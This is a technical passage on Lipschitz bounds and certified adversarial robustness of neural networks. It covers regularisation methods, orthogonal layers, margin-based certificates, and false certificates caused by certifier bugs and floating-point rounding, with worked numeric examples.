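A penalty can also target the average gradient or the largest one. *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (2018) includes both in its objective but uses only the average to defend against attacks. The two can differ greatly. Across C's ball, the average slope is 8, below L = 10, but the largest is 80. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* acknowledges that even the largest gradient among the data points is only a lower estimate of the Lipschitz constant. The slope may be steeper between those points.

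### Adversarial Lipschitz regularisation

Much of the work on slope penalties came from image generation. A generative adversarial network trains a generator to produce images and a second network to judge them. In the Wasserstein version, the second network, called a critic, has to satisfy the all-pairs Lipschitz condition with L = 1. Its first designers clipped the critic's weights. Gulrajani and colleagues replaced this in 2017 with a gradient penalty, computed at points between real and generated images:

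(‖∇f(x)‖ − 1)²

This also penalises slopes below 1, which suits an ideal critic but would make a robust classifier steeper than necessary. Petzka and colleagues proposed two one-sided versions in 2018:

max(0, ‖∇f(x)‖ − 1)²  
max(0, |f(x) − f(x′)| / ‖x − x′‖ − 1)²

The ratio version worked only on toy problems, so they used the gradient. Adler and Lunz suggested that this is because the gradient measures the slope in all directions at once, while a ratio measures it along a single line.

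In *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization*, Dávid Terjék suggested that the ratio had failed because random pairs of points are far from the worst pair. He replaced them with a search adapted from virtual adversarial training. For each data point, the procedure is:

1. Use power iteration, as in virtual adversarial training, to find a direction in which the output changes quickly.
2. Draw a distance at random from a chosen range and move that far from the data point.
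3. Penalise max(0, ratio − K), where K is the permitted Lipschitz constant.

The random distance is the main change from virtual adversarial training, which always perturbs the input by the full radius of the allowed ball. With a fixed distance and K = 0, the ratio is the output distance divided by a constant, so Terjék could present virtual adversarial training as a special case of his method.

In C, drawing a distance uniformly between 0 and 0.1 finds a violation 80% of the time wherever the clipped difference would have stalled. It finds the full ratio of 80 only 10% of the time, because it samples all distances equally instead of searching for the worst one. Terjék acknowledged that the approximation is perfect only if the ratio is the same at every distance, and left better searches to future work.

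In a toy problem with two inputs, he got the best results with distances between 0.000001 and 0.00001. At that scale the ratio is practically a slope at the data point, and the results resembled those of a one-sided gradient penalty, except in networks with batch normalisation (which rescales values within the network during training), where his method produced much smoother functions. He advised developers to watch how many violations the search finds in each batch. If it finds none, the range of distances may be wrong or the penalty already too strong. If it finds one for every data point, K may be too small or the penalty too weak.

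On CIFAR-10, a generator trained with such a critic produced images with an average Fréchet inception distance (a measure of how far generated images are from real ones) of 12.96. Terjék's own run with the one-sided gradient penalty reached 15.42 at best by the end of training. These figures measure image quality, not robustness. The critic's gradient norms settled at about 5 although K was 1, so the penalty reduced the slope without enforcing the bound.

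He also trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with only 4,000 labelled images. It reached 83.54% accuracy, compared with 82.46% for virtual adversarial training, a gain he did not consider very significant. Holding the clean output fixed in the weight update was important for the classifier, but letting both outputs change worked better for the critic.

### The gliding drone under a Lipschitz bound

A Lipschitz bound suits a controller, which has no class to preserve and should not respond sharply to a small change in flight. One requirement Flinkow and colleagues set for their gliding drone was Lipschitz robustness with L = 0.3 in the Euclidean norm. Their search used 50 PGD steps and 80 random restarts. The controller's output ranges from 0.181 to 0.193, so the table also gives the root mean squared prediction error as a share of that range.

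| Training | Prediction error | Share of output range | Constraint accuracy (%) | Constraint security (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.00036 | 3% | 57.81 | 0 |
| DL2 | 0.00185 | 15% | 100 | 71.88 |
| Fuzzy logic | 0.00217 | 18% | 100 | 93.75 |

Security rose sharply, but the prediction error grew about fivefold with DL2 and sixfold with fuzzy logic. The other three requirements increased it by a factor of between 2 and 3.5. A controller with a constant output would be useless, yet it would score 100% on both constraint measures. If the correct outputs were spread evenly over their range, its error would be 29% of the range. On that assumption, the DL2 network's error was almost halfway between the baseline's and the constant controller's, and the fuzzy-logic network's was a little more than halfway.

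The region was also much larger than a small ball. The formula limits only the drone's height, to within 2 metres of the desired path. Flinkow and colleagues' convention lets the other five inputs take any value in the range of the data. The requirement therefore compares the output in one flight state with outputs in very different states, where a good controller should often respond differently. This probably explains some of the lost accuracy.

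L = 0.3 is hard to interpret because it cannot apply to inputs and outputs measured in physical units. In those units, outputs within their normal range differ by at most 0.012, so the bound could fail only for states less than 0.04 apart. Random states are nearly always further apart than that, yet the baseline failed on 42% of random samples. Flinkow and colleagues must have rescaled the inputs, the outputs or both, but they do not explain how.

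Every percentage in the table is a multiple of 1/64, which suggests a test on 64 flight states. DL2 would then have been secure on 46 of them and fuzzy logic on 60. The choice of states can't explain so wide a gap, but the comparison doesn't show how much the results vary across repeated training runs.

The difference in losses could plausibly explain the gap. The 2025 framework extends the library from the 2024 comparison of logics, so training with its fuzzy logic probably used the ratio, while training with DL2 used the difference. A steep violation close to the clean state counts fully in the ratio but hardly at all in the difference. The attacks may have differed too. In the code that Flinkow presents, PGD takes the chosen logic as a setting and maximises that logic's loss. If the tests worked the same way, the DL2 figure came from an attack on the difference and the fuzzy-logic figure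 from an attack on the ratio. Both losses are flat wherever the bound holds, so both security figures are best read as upper limits.

In the current library, the same code applies softmax before measuring output distance, which supports the view that δ = 0.05 limited probabilities in the earlier MNIST experiment. The code does not apply softmax for the Lipschitz property. In a classifier trained with this library, L therefore applies to logits and δ to probabilities, so a developer cannot compare Lε with δ directly.

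### A looser bound for the verifier

Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, introduced the drone problem and tried to both train and verify a controller. They trained a much smaller network, with layers of 6, 4 and 1 units, to imitate a conventional controller in nine simulated flights. They used PGD to search for a bad input in an ε-ball around each training state. For each pair of training state and bad input, they computed the ratio of the output change to the input change, and they added the largest ratio to the prediction error.

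This loss has no L, so it keeps reducing the slope however gentle the slope already is. Because it uses only the largest ratio, it corrects only the steepest data point until another becomes the steepest. The search also seems to have targeted the regression error instead of the ratio, since Kessler and colleagues changed PGD to maximise that error. This can lead to an input with a modest ratio. In C, if the correct output is 5, a step of 0.04 from x = 0.005 lands at 0.045. The error is flat there, so the search stops with a ratio of 18 instead of 80.

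For verification they used Marabou through Vehicle, and could not include the input distance in the formula. They checked this condition in its place:

‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ L*/ε

This is output-distance robustness with δ = L*/ε, as Kessler and colleagues state. But a Lipschitz constant of L* implies a bound of L*ε, so they should have used δ = L*ε, which Marabou could have checked in the same way. For ε = 0.01, the bound they used is 10,000 times looser. It also grows as the ball shrinks, when it should shrink too.

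They tested four values of L* and four of ε, each ranging from 0.00001 to 0.01. In ten of the 16 combinations, the limit L*/ε is 1 or more. The inputs were normalised to between 0 and 1, and the outputs almost certainly were too, because some networks failed a limit of 0.1, which is eight times the raw output range. A limit of 1 therefore allows the output to cross its entire range. Both networks scored 100% in all ten combinations, but these limits are too loose for the scores to be informative. The table below shows the other six, with the slope needed to violate the limit at the edge of the ball and, in the last two columns, the percentage of training states that Marabou verified.

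| ε | L* | Limit L*/ε | Slope needed to exceed it | Ordinary training | Lipschitz training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 96.1 | 99.7 |
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 100 | 98.5 | 99.7 |
| 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.01 | 10 | 17.0 | 23.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 10 | timed out | 92.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1 | timed out | 13.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.1 | timed out | 0 |

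Kessler and colleagues interpret the table as showing a marginal improvement, and the network with Lipschitz training scored higher in all three cells where both networks have results. But it is doubtful that the failures reflect steep slopes. Two cells correspond to the same slope of 10, yet the network with Lipschitz training passed 23.9% of the time in one and 92.5% in the other. The scores vary much more closely with the limit than with the slope. A small network would also have to be very steep to change its output by more than 0.1 within a ball of radius 0.0001, as the ordinary network apparently did for 3.9% of states.

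A possible cause is that their printed Vehicle code takes the reference output from a list of training outputs. If these were the recorded targets, a network could fail because its prediction was wrong. The code also checks only whether the output falls too far below the reference, so it would miss an equally large rise.

Kessler and colleagues separately tested the whole drone in simulated flight using CORA, a tool that computes a region guaranteed to contain every possible path from a set of starting states. They let the starting height vary and fixed the other five quantities. After 20 seconds, all paths with the Lipschitz-trained controller lay within a distance of 2 from the target line, while the computed region for the ordinary controller extended beyond that distance. They caution that the two networks may also have differed in how well they had learned to steer.

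## Lipschitz bounds built into the weights

An inner search checks only some pairs of inputs, so the largest ratio of output distance to input distance it finds is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. The weights can provide an upper bound. If each layer stretches distances by at most a known factor, the product of these factors bounds the ratio for every pair of inputs. Training can limit this product without an inner search. A small enough product guarantees Lipschitz and output-distance robustness around every clean input, but a guarantee about the class also requires a large enough margin between the class scores.

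### From layer norms to one constant

A linear layer turns x into Wx + b. For two inputs u and v, b cancels and the outputs differ by W(u − v). The operator norm ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. Distances here are Euclidean unless the text names another norm, and under this norm ‖W‖ is the largest singular value of W, also known as the spectral norm. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so its factor is at most 1. For a network with n layers,

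L = ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖Wₙ‖

The two-input classifier has only one layer, so its L is the √10, or about 3.16, found earlier.

### Keeping the norms at 1

Most methods aim for a norm of 1 in every layer, which keeps the product of the norms at 1 at any depth. Brau and colleagues sort the methods by whether the constraint is in the loss, the network or the optimiser.

A developer can add the penalty (β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖² to the loss, where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. The penalty is zero only when W is orthogonal, meaning that it preserves the length of every vector. Its gradient pushes all singular values towards 1, but the prediction loss opposes this, so training usually stops near an orthogonal matrix without reaching one. Small excesses over 1 compound across layers, so a norm of 1.05 in each of 20 layers gives a product of 2.65.

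Normalisation builds the constraint into the network, which stores a free matrix θ and applies θ/‖θ‖. Multiplying θ by a positive number doesn't change the applied weights, so the gradient is always at right angles to θ. For example, θ = (3, 4) has norm 5, so the network applies (0.6, 0.8). If the loss gradient with respect to these applied weights is (1, 0), the gradient that reaches θ is (0.128, −0.096), which is shorter partly because the chain rule divides by 5.

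Projection instead takes an ordinary gradient step and then replaces the result with the nearest permitted matrix, which undoes any part of the step that breaks the constraint.

Limiting the largest singular value still lets the others shrink. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by Wᵀ at every layer, so the gradient along a direction with singular value 0.5 halves each time and falls to about a thousandth of its size after ten layers. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, warn that simply stacking normalised layers makes gradients vanish this way. Orthogonal layers avoid the problem because they preserve the gradient's length.

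The activation function has to preserve length too. ReLU zeroes the gradient wherever its input is negative, and a ReLU network that preserved gradient length everywhere could compute only affine functions. Béthune and colleagues use GroupSort2, which sorts values in pairs. Sorting only reorders the values, so it preserves length in both the forward and backward passes.

One way to construct an orthogonal matrix is to take the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ, which is orthogonal for every θ. Training must then differentiate through the exponential at every step. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, avoid this by putting the constraint in the optimiser. If G is the loss gradient at an orthogonal matrix W, they keep only

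G − W · (WᵀG + GᵀW)/2

This removes the part of the gradient that would stretch or shrink vectors. The two-input classifier's matrix, divided by √10, is a rotation, so such an update can only rotate it further. The optimiser then moves along the set of orthogonal matrices, again using a matrix exponential. Each step is small, so the first few terms of the exponential's series are usually enough, and resetting to the nearest orthogonal matrix once per epoch removes the accumulated error.

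Convolutions are harder to constrain. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution that treats each channel separately and preserves all distances can only shift the image and possibly flip its sign. Their network, LipNeXt, therefore uses shifts to combine information from neighbouring positions and orthogonal matrices to mix the channels.

### From margin to radius

Suppose a perturbation has length r. The list of logit changes then has length at most Lr. The margin falls fastest if the true class's logit drops by some amount a, one rival's rises by a and the others stay put. That list has length √2 · a and reduces the margin by 2a, which is √2 times the length. The margin therefore falls by at most √2 · Lr, and the predicted class cannot change within the radius

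margin / (√2 · L)

This is the Euclidean case of the radius rule given earlier, and computing it takes one run of the network. For the two-input classifier, the margin of 1 gives a radius of 1/(1.414 × 3.162) = 0.224. As a function of the input, the margin is 4x₁ − 2x₂, whose gradient has length 4.47, so the distance to the decision boundary is also 1/4.47 = 0.224. The certificate is exact because the matrix is a multiple of an orthogonal one.

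*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) uses a tighter bound for each pair of classes. It multiplies the norms of all layers except the last by the length of the difference between the two classes' rows in the last layer. Suppose both logits of the two-input classifier also contained the term 10x₁. The margin would not change, but the norm would rise to 16.0, so the general rule would certify a radius of only 0.044. The difference between the rows would still be (4, −2), so the pairwise rule would still give 0.224.

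### Why L alone does not constrain the class

Dividing both logits of the two-input classifier by 100 reduces L to 0.0316 and the margin to 0.01. The prediction stays the same for every input, and the certified radius is still 0.224. Béthune and colleagues use this argument to show that a 1-Lipschitz network can have any decision boundary an ordinary network can. Dividing an ordinary network's logits by its Lipschitz constant makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing its accuracy or resistance to attack.

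They also trained a 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with all labels randomized. It fitted 99.96% of the training images. With another loss, a network classified 91% of the training images robustly within a radius of 36/255, but its accuracy on new images was 1%, the same as guessing. Certified radii on training images therefore don't show that a network has learned anything useful.

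For a regression network, by contrast, a limit on L is a real restriction, because dividing the output by 100 makes it wrong.

A large margin also doesn't show that a network is robust unless its Lipschitz constant L is known. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of about 0.07 was enough to reduce it to zero, while a 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24.

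Ordinary training encourages these fragile margins. Doubling the weights of the two-input classifier raises its margin to 2 and lowers its cross-entropy from 0.31 to 0.13 without moving the boundary. Béthune and colleagues prove that driving cross-entropy to zero on data with more than one class forces L to infinity. In an MNIST network they trained, the largest layer norm grew fivefold over 25 epochs while accuracy stayed around 99%. With L fixed, training can't increase the margin by scaling up the weights, so it has to move the boundary.

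### How the loss trades accuracy for radius

Cross-entropy cannot reach zero when L is fixed at 1. For example, if a two-class network has a single output f whose sign gives the class, its outputs for two images at a distance of 1 can differ by at most 1. If the images belong to different classes, the best balanced outputs are 0.5 and −0.5, each with a loss of 0.47. Béthune and colleagues multiply the output by a temperature τ inside the loss, which reduces the loss for these same outputs to 0.00005 each when τ = 20.

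The temperature also changes which images have the most influence on training. Suppose one image is on the correct side of the boundary with |f| = 0.5 and another is on the wrong side with |f| = 0.1. The loss gradients with respect to their outputs have magnitudes 0.38 and 0.52 at τ = 1, but 0.00005 and 0.88 at τ = 20, leaving out a common factor of τ. A low temperature therefore makes training raise the average margin, even if some images stay misclassified. At a high temperature, training concentrates on images near the boundary or on the wrong side of it.

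In the low-temperature limit, the network becomes the critic of a Wasserstein generative adversarial network. Béthune and colleagues construct a data set of 40 points on which no such critic can classify more than 52.5% correctly, although the classes do not overlap.

They measured the trade-off on CIFAR-10 with a small network and no data augmentation. Certified accuracy is the percentage of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated size.

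| τ | Clean accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 | Under attack, 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 62.8 | 30.8 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 52.5 |
| 4 | 62.1 | 42.9 | 25.5 | 13.1 | 56.8 |
| 2 | 56.8 | 44.6 | 33.0 | 23.1 | 53.5 |
| 1 | 51.0 | 43.3 | 36.2 | 29.3 | 48.2 |
| 0.5 | 45.0 | 39.8 | 34.8 | 30.4 | 43.4 |

The best temperature falls as the radius grows, from 2 at 36/255 to 1 at 72/255 and 0.5 at 108/255. Comparing two 1-Lipschitz designs at a single temperature can therefore be misleading. Brau and colleagues divide the logits by their temperature, so their high temperatures correspond to low values of τ.

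A margin loss sets the radius directly:

max(0, √2 · Lε − margin)

It is zero once the network certifies the image at ε. For the two-input classifier, it is zero at ε = 0.1 and 0.34 at ε = 0.3. Training with a larger ε trades more accuracy for larger radii.

GloRo, a method by Leino and colleagues, builds the same condition into the cross-entropy loss. It adds an extra class whose logit is the largest rival logit plus √2 · Lε. This class has the highest logit exactly when the network cannot certify the image, so ordinary training against it increases the margin.

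### Why the product overestimates the slope

The product of the layers' norms overestimates the network's Lipschitz constant unless the direction each layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose we add two layers before the two-input classifier. The first doubles x₁ and halves x₂, and the second reverses this. For positive inputs, the network still computes the same function, but each new layer has a norm of 2, so the product rises from 3.16 to 12.6 and the certified radius falls from 0.224 to 0.056. Orthogonal layers cannot cause this error because they preserve length in every direction.

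ReLU causes another error. Network C computes its clamp with ReLU(100x + 1) and ReLU(100x − 1), weighted by 0.8 and −0.8. The layer norms are 141 and 1.13, so their product is 160, twice C's true constant of 80. The product is too large because it allows for the two units' effects adding up, but they cancel wherever both units are active.

Local bounds use the fact that many ReLUs cannot switch within a given ball. Within 0.005 of C's clean input, the first unit is always on and the second always off, so the slope is exactly 80. Within 0.03 of x = 0.05, both are on and the slope is zero. In the full ball of radius 0.1 around the clean input, both units can switch, so each contributes a slope factor between 0 and 1, which still limits the total slope to 80. A local constant can guarantee the class only inside the ball where the constant holds.

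Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, tighten local Lipschitz bounds under the max norm by replacing some of the ReLUs that can switch with straight lines. They choose mainly the ReLUs whose uncertainty most affects the next layer, then fine-tune the network with adversarial training. They state that a line with a slope of at most 1 never raises the local Lipschitz constant, but it can raise the true constant. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, and replacing the second ReLU with a line of slope 1 doubles the slope for positive x. For slopes between 0 and 1, the claim holds for an upper bound that already allows each switching ReLU any slope in that range.

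Norm-preserving layers don't remove all the slack in the Lipschitz bound. At τ = 8, Béthune and colleagues certified 30.8% of images at a radius of 36/255, but an attack left 52.5% correctly classified. The true robust accuracy lies between the two. Part of the gap may come from their convolution layers, which have a guaranteed Lipschitz bound but are not exactly orthogonal.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

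Brau and colleagues' October 2026 tutorial does not rank the designs, but it includes the two with the strongest recent results, BRONet (Lai and colleagues, 2025) and LipNeXt. The table gives the percentages Hu and colleagues report for Euclidean radii. The earlier network is BRONet in every row except the last, where it is LiResNet, from 2023.

| Data set | Radius | Earlier network: clean | Earlier network: certified | LipNeXt: clean | LipNeXt: certified |
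|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 87.2 | 78.3 | 92.7 | 81.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 87.2 | 54.5 | 92.7 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 36/255 | 61.6 | 49.1 | 63.6 | 55.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 36/255 | 41.2 | 29.0 | 45.5 | 35.0 |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 52.3 | 40.7 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| ImageNet | 1 | 18.8 | 14.2 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

Both networks trained on extra images from a generative model on the two CIFAR sets. On ImageNet at 36/255, only BRONet used such images, and its certified accuracy without them was 37.6%. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement in which doubling the CIFAR-10 training set added about five percentage points of certified accuracy.

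Much of LipNeXt's lead comes from size. Its best CIFAR-10 network has 512 million parameters, compared with BRONet's 68 million, and its best ImageNet network has 2 billion. At a similar size and without extra training images, LipNeXt certified 71.2% of CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255, compared with 70.6% for BRONet. But increasing LipNeXt's size improved its results on ImageNet, whereas earlier designs had soon stopped improving as they grew.

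These radii are small. If all 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image change by the same amount, a Euclidean radius of 36/255 guarantees the class only for changes up to about 0.65/255 per value, less than one step in an 8-bit image. The attacks on CIFAR-10 described earlier allowed changes of 8/255 per value, about twelve times as much.

Randomised smoothing is the main competitor to Lipschitz networks, and *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names the two as the leading approaches under the Euclidean norm. Smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. Brau and colleagues show that its certificate also follows from a Lipschitz bound, because averaging over the noise limits how fast the class probabilities can change. Smoothing works with any classifier, but it takes many runs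 per input and its guarantee holds only at a chosen confidence level.

### False certificates

A certificate is valid only if the program's value of L is at least as large as the true value. Tobler and colleagues found that GloRo's published certifier could violate this condition. They trained an ordinary MNIST network, then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. This leaves the product of the norms essentially unchanged, but a bug made the program compute a far smaller L. The program reported that 98.42% of test images were correctly classified and robust at a Euclidean radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found successful attacks within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 images.

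Another bug certified any output whose logits were all equal, at any radius, although the margin there is zero.

Power iteration, the usual way of computing a spectral norm, is also unsafe because it approaches the norm from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the radius too large. Virtual adversarial training uses the same method to find a direction. Here, it repeatedly multiplies a vector by WᵀW and measures how much W stretches the vector at each step. For a matrix that multiplies x₁ by 3 and leaves x₂ unchanged, the spectral norm is 3, and the estimates starting from (1, 10) are 1.04, 2.14 and 2.98. Gram iteration, which repeatedly squares WᵀW, approaches the norm from above, with estimates of 3.16, 3.009 and 3.0001 for the same matrix.

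Power iteration underestimates a layer's Lipschitz constant, so a measured value above the layer's limit still proves that the layer exceeds it. Béthune and colleagues used this method to test convolution layers that were supposed to be 1-Lipschitz, measured constants above 1, and chose a different layer.

To fix this, Tobler and colleagues wrote a new certifier that uses Gram iteration in exact arithmetic. They proved the code correct in Dafny, a language whose compiler checks such proofs. The proof covers the certifier's own calculation, but the network still runs in floating point, which rounds results.

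*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested whether this rounding matters. Using 32-bit numbers, Murray found false certificates from the verified program on all three image classifiers tested, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the radii normally used for these networks, a search over ordinary 8-bit images found none.

An attacker who controls the weights can change that. Murray added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled it in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this has almost no effect, and L does not change. But neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so rounding destroys small differences before the cancellation. The network kept 98.33% accuracy, and the certifier approved 9,549 test images at radius 0.3. At least 24 of those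 certificates were false, because Murray found a differently classified image within the radius. Similar changes produced at least 204 false certificates on Fashion-MNIST and at least 370 on CIFAR-10.

In low-precision formats, rounding is also a concern without an attacker. With 16-bit numbers, Murray found false certificates on the unmodified networks at radii up to about 0.009. LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that rounds more coarsely than the one Murray tested. Brau and colleagues caution that LipNeXt's guarantee depends on the arithmetic used throughout the process.

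No larger L can fix the problem, because rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray instead adds a separate allowance to the test:

margin > (slope limit for the margin) · ε + (largest possible rounding error in the ball)

Murray's certifier rejected every certificate he had refuted. It lost little certified accuracy except on CIFAR-10, where measuring the network's rounding errors in advance recovered most of the loss. It computes the norms with Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic and tracks the rounding error, which is orders of magnitude faster than using exact arithmetic. Murray verified the underlying theory with a proof assistant, but he ran a separate Python implementation that has not been verified this way.

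## What standard adversarial training covers and misses

Standard adversarial training reduces the worst cross-entropy in the ball, computed with the true label. Suppose the true maximum around a data point is at most τ. Cross-entropy is −ln p_y, where p_y is the probability of the true class, so at every input in the ball

p_y ≥ e^(−τ)

This gives strong classification robustness for any threshold η below e^(−τ). If τ is below ln 2 (about 0.69), the true class has more than half the probability everywhere in the ball, so the network also has classification robustness. Strong classification robustness also limits any change in probability to 1 − η, so the network has output-distance robustness on probabilities with δ = 1 − e^(−τ).

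The table compares these limits with the actual behaviour of the four one-input networks.

| Network | Worst cross-entropy | Lowest p_y | Limit on probability change | Actual probability change | Actual logit change | Largest ratio on logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.127 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.113 | 3 | 30 |
| B | 0.798 | 0.450 | 0.550 | 0.124 | 0.5 | 5 |
| C | 0.015 | 0.985 | 0.015 | 0.008 | 0.8 | 80 |
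| D | 0.011 | 0.989 | 0.011 | 0.004 | 0.5 | 5 |

C and D have almost the same worst loss, so adversarial training has little left to correct in either. But C is 16 times as steep as D, and its slope is eight times the limit of L = 10.

A low loss doesn't limit how far the logits move either. Keeping the loss at or below τ throughout the ball keeps the margin at or above −ln(e^τ − 1), which is 2 for A, but sets no upper limit on the margin. Multiplying A's logits by ten gives a margin of 50 + 300x. The worst loss falls from 0.127 to about 0.000000002, while the largest logit change rises from 3 to 30 and the slope from 30 to 300.

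A low worst loss doesn't limit the slope, even when the slope is measured on probabilities. If C's output rose and fell within 0.0001 of the clean input instead of 0.01, its worst loss would stay at 0.015, but the largest ratio of probability change to input change would rise from 0.8 to 81.

With two classes, the prediction at the worst input is correct if the loss there is below ln 2 (about 0.69) and wrong if it is above. With ten classes, a worst loss between 0.69 and 2.30 doesn't determine whether the prediction is correct. Above 2.30, which is ln 10, the true class has less than a tenth of the probability at the worst input, so some other class must have a higher probability.

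All of this applies to one data point, but the loss reported during training is usually an average over many. Cross-entropy is never negative, so an average worst loss of 0.1 means that at most about 14% of the data points can have a worst loss of ln 2 or more, though the average doesn't show which ones.

### The search gives a lower bound

These guarantees need an upper bound on the worst loss in the ball, but PGD provides a lower bound. It finds one input, and another may have a higher loss.

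Suppose a network's margin is 5 until x = 0.06, falls to −2 by x = 0.061 and then stays constant. A search starting from x = 0.02 has no gradient to follow, so it finds a loss of 0.0067. Setting τ to this value would imply a guaranteed probability of at least 0.993 for the true class, but beyond x = 0.061 the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13.

Only a verifier, or a bound computed from the weights, can turn a low training loss into a guarantee.

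### Regression

For a regression network, adversarial training minimises the worst prediction error in the ball. If every output in the ball is within τ of the same target, f(x) and f(x₀) differ by at most 2τ. With squared error, τ is the square root of the worst loss. For the gliding drone, a worst error of 0.001 would limit the change in output to 0.002, a sixth of the output range.

More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, prove a result in the other direction. If the average squared error at the clean inputs is e and the network has Lipschitz constant L, the average worst squared error in balls of Euclidean radius ε is at most

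(√e + Lε)²

With e = 0.04, L = 3 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.25. One-point Lipschitz robustness is enough because the proof compares each perturbed input only with its own clean input. Replacing Lε with δ gives the same result for output-distance robustness.

In regression, then, a low worst-case error is equivalent, up to constant factors, to having both a low clean error and a small output change. The slope is still unconstrained, since the output can change by 2τ over an arbitrarily short distance.

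The bound covers only the training points. More and colleagues use it to show that a smooth network can fit noise and still have a low worst-case training error. Suppose the targets contain noise with variance 0.25, the clean training error is 0.04 and Lε is 0.1. The worst-case training error is at most 0.09, but the expected error on new data is at least 0.25.

### The disagreement over the target

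Researchers disagree about which property adversarial training aims at. Casadio and colleagues say it aims at output-distance robustness and none of the other three properties. To identify the logical property that the worst-case prediction loss trains for, they assume a maximum acceptable output change δ. In their 2025 framework, Flinkow and colleagues say the aim is accurate prediction on perturbed inputs, so that similar inputs receive the same class. They also cite Casadio and colleagues for the claim that adversarial training improves output-distance robustness.

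Much of the difference comes from whether the network outputs probabilities or raw scores. The next table shows which properties follow from a low enough worst-case cross-entropy for each type of output.

| Property | Follows for probabilities | Follows for raw scores | Assigned by Casadio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | yes | yes | no |
| Strong classification | yes | no | no |
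| Output-distance | yes | no | yes |
| Lipschitz | no | no | no |

The strong classification property fails on raw scores because cross-entropy depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of −50 for the true class and −60 for the only other class give a loss of 0.00005, although −50 is far below a threshold of 0.52.

Casadio and colleagues assign adversarial training to output-distance robustness. This is correct when the network outputs probabilities, but two other properties also follow from the same loss. The networks they trained use clamped raw scores, for which only classification robustness follows, and they do not assign adversarial training to that property. In their attack tests, adversarial training helped against violations of both strong classification robustness and output-distance robustness.

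Casadio and colleagues' treatment of data augmentation also counts against the assignment. They say that augmentation targets classification robustness, yet augmentation and adversarial training both apply cross-entropy with the true label to altered inputs. The two methods differ in how they choose those inputs, and Casadio and colleagues stress that this choice is independent of the robustness property.

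In their 2025 framework, Flinkow and colleagues write that adversarial training finds a perturbation that breaks the output-distance bound and then trains the network to classify the perturbed input correctly. However, the objective they give later uses the prediction loss for both steps, and a search that maximizes that loss can miss violations of the bound. In the earlier example of an unclear handwritten 7, one perturbation raised the probability of a 7 from 51% to 91%. This change breaks any bound tighter than 0.40, but it lowers the cross-entropy from 0.67 to 0.09, so the search moves away from it.

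The bound on probability change still holds for that image, but it is almost useless. With a clean probability of 51%, τ is at least 0.67, so the bound is at least 0.49. Casadio and colleagues value output-distance robustness mainly for such uncertain images, where adversarial training guarantees least.

"Adversarial training" can also refer to methods with other losses. Methods such as TRADES, which use the distance from the clean output in both the search and the weight update, directly target output-distance robustness. Training with the standard loss is better described as targeting correct classification, with steady probabilities as a by-product when the network is confident.

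### The link to the operator norm

The title of *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* suggests that adversarial training does limit slopes. Kevin Roth, Yannic Kilcher and Thomas Hofmann prove this for a different loss, under four conditions:

1. The search maximises the ℓq distance between the clean and the perturbed logits.
2. The whole ball lies within one affine piece of a ReLU network.
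3. The step size of PGD goes to infinity, so each step jumps to the edge of the ball in the direction of the newest gradient.
4. The perturbation norm ℓp and the output norm ℓq are each ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞.

Under these conditions, adversarial training is equivalent to penalising the operator norm of the Jacobian J (the largest factor by which J can stretch a vector), as computed by power iteration. The penalty is called "data-dependent" because it uses the Jacobian at each data point instead of the norms of the weight matrices.

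The second condition matters most. Within one affine piece, an input change v changes the logits by Jv, so the largest logit change in the ball is ε times the operator norm of J. For the two-input classifier under the max norm, that is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. Each round of the search multiplies the current direction by J to get the change in logits, then multiplies the result by the transpose of J to find a better input direction. Starting from (1, 0), one round gives (1, 1), which achieves the factor of 4.

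Computing the operator norm exactly is NP-hard for some pairs of norms, including max-norm perturbations with Euclidean output distance. The theorem still applies because it equates two search procedures and does not require either to find the true maximum.

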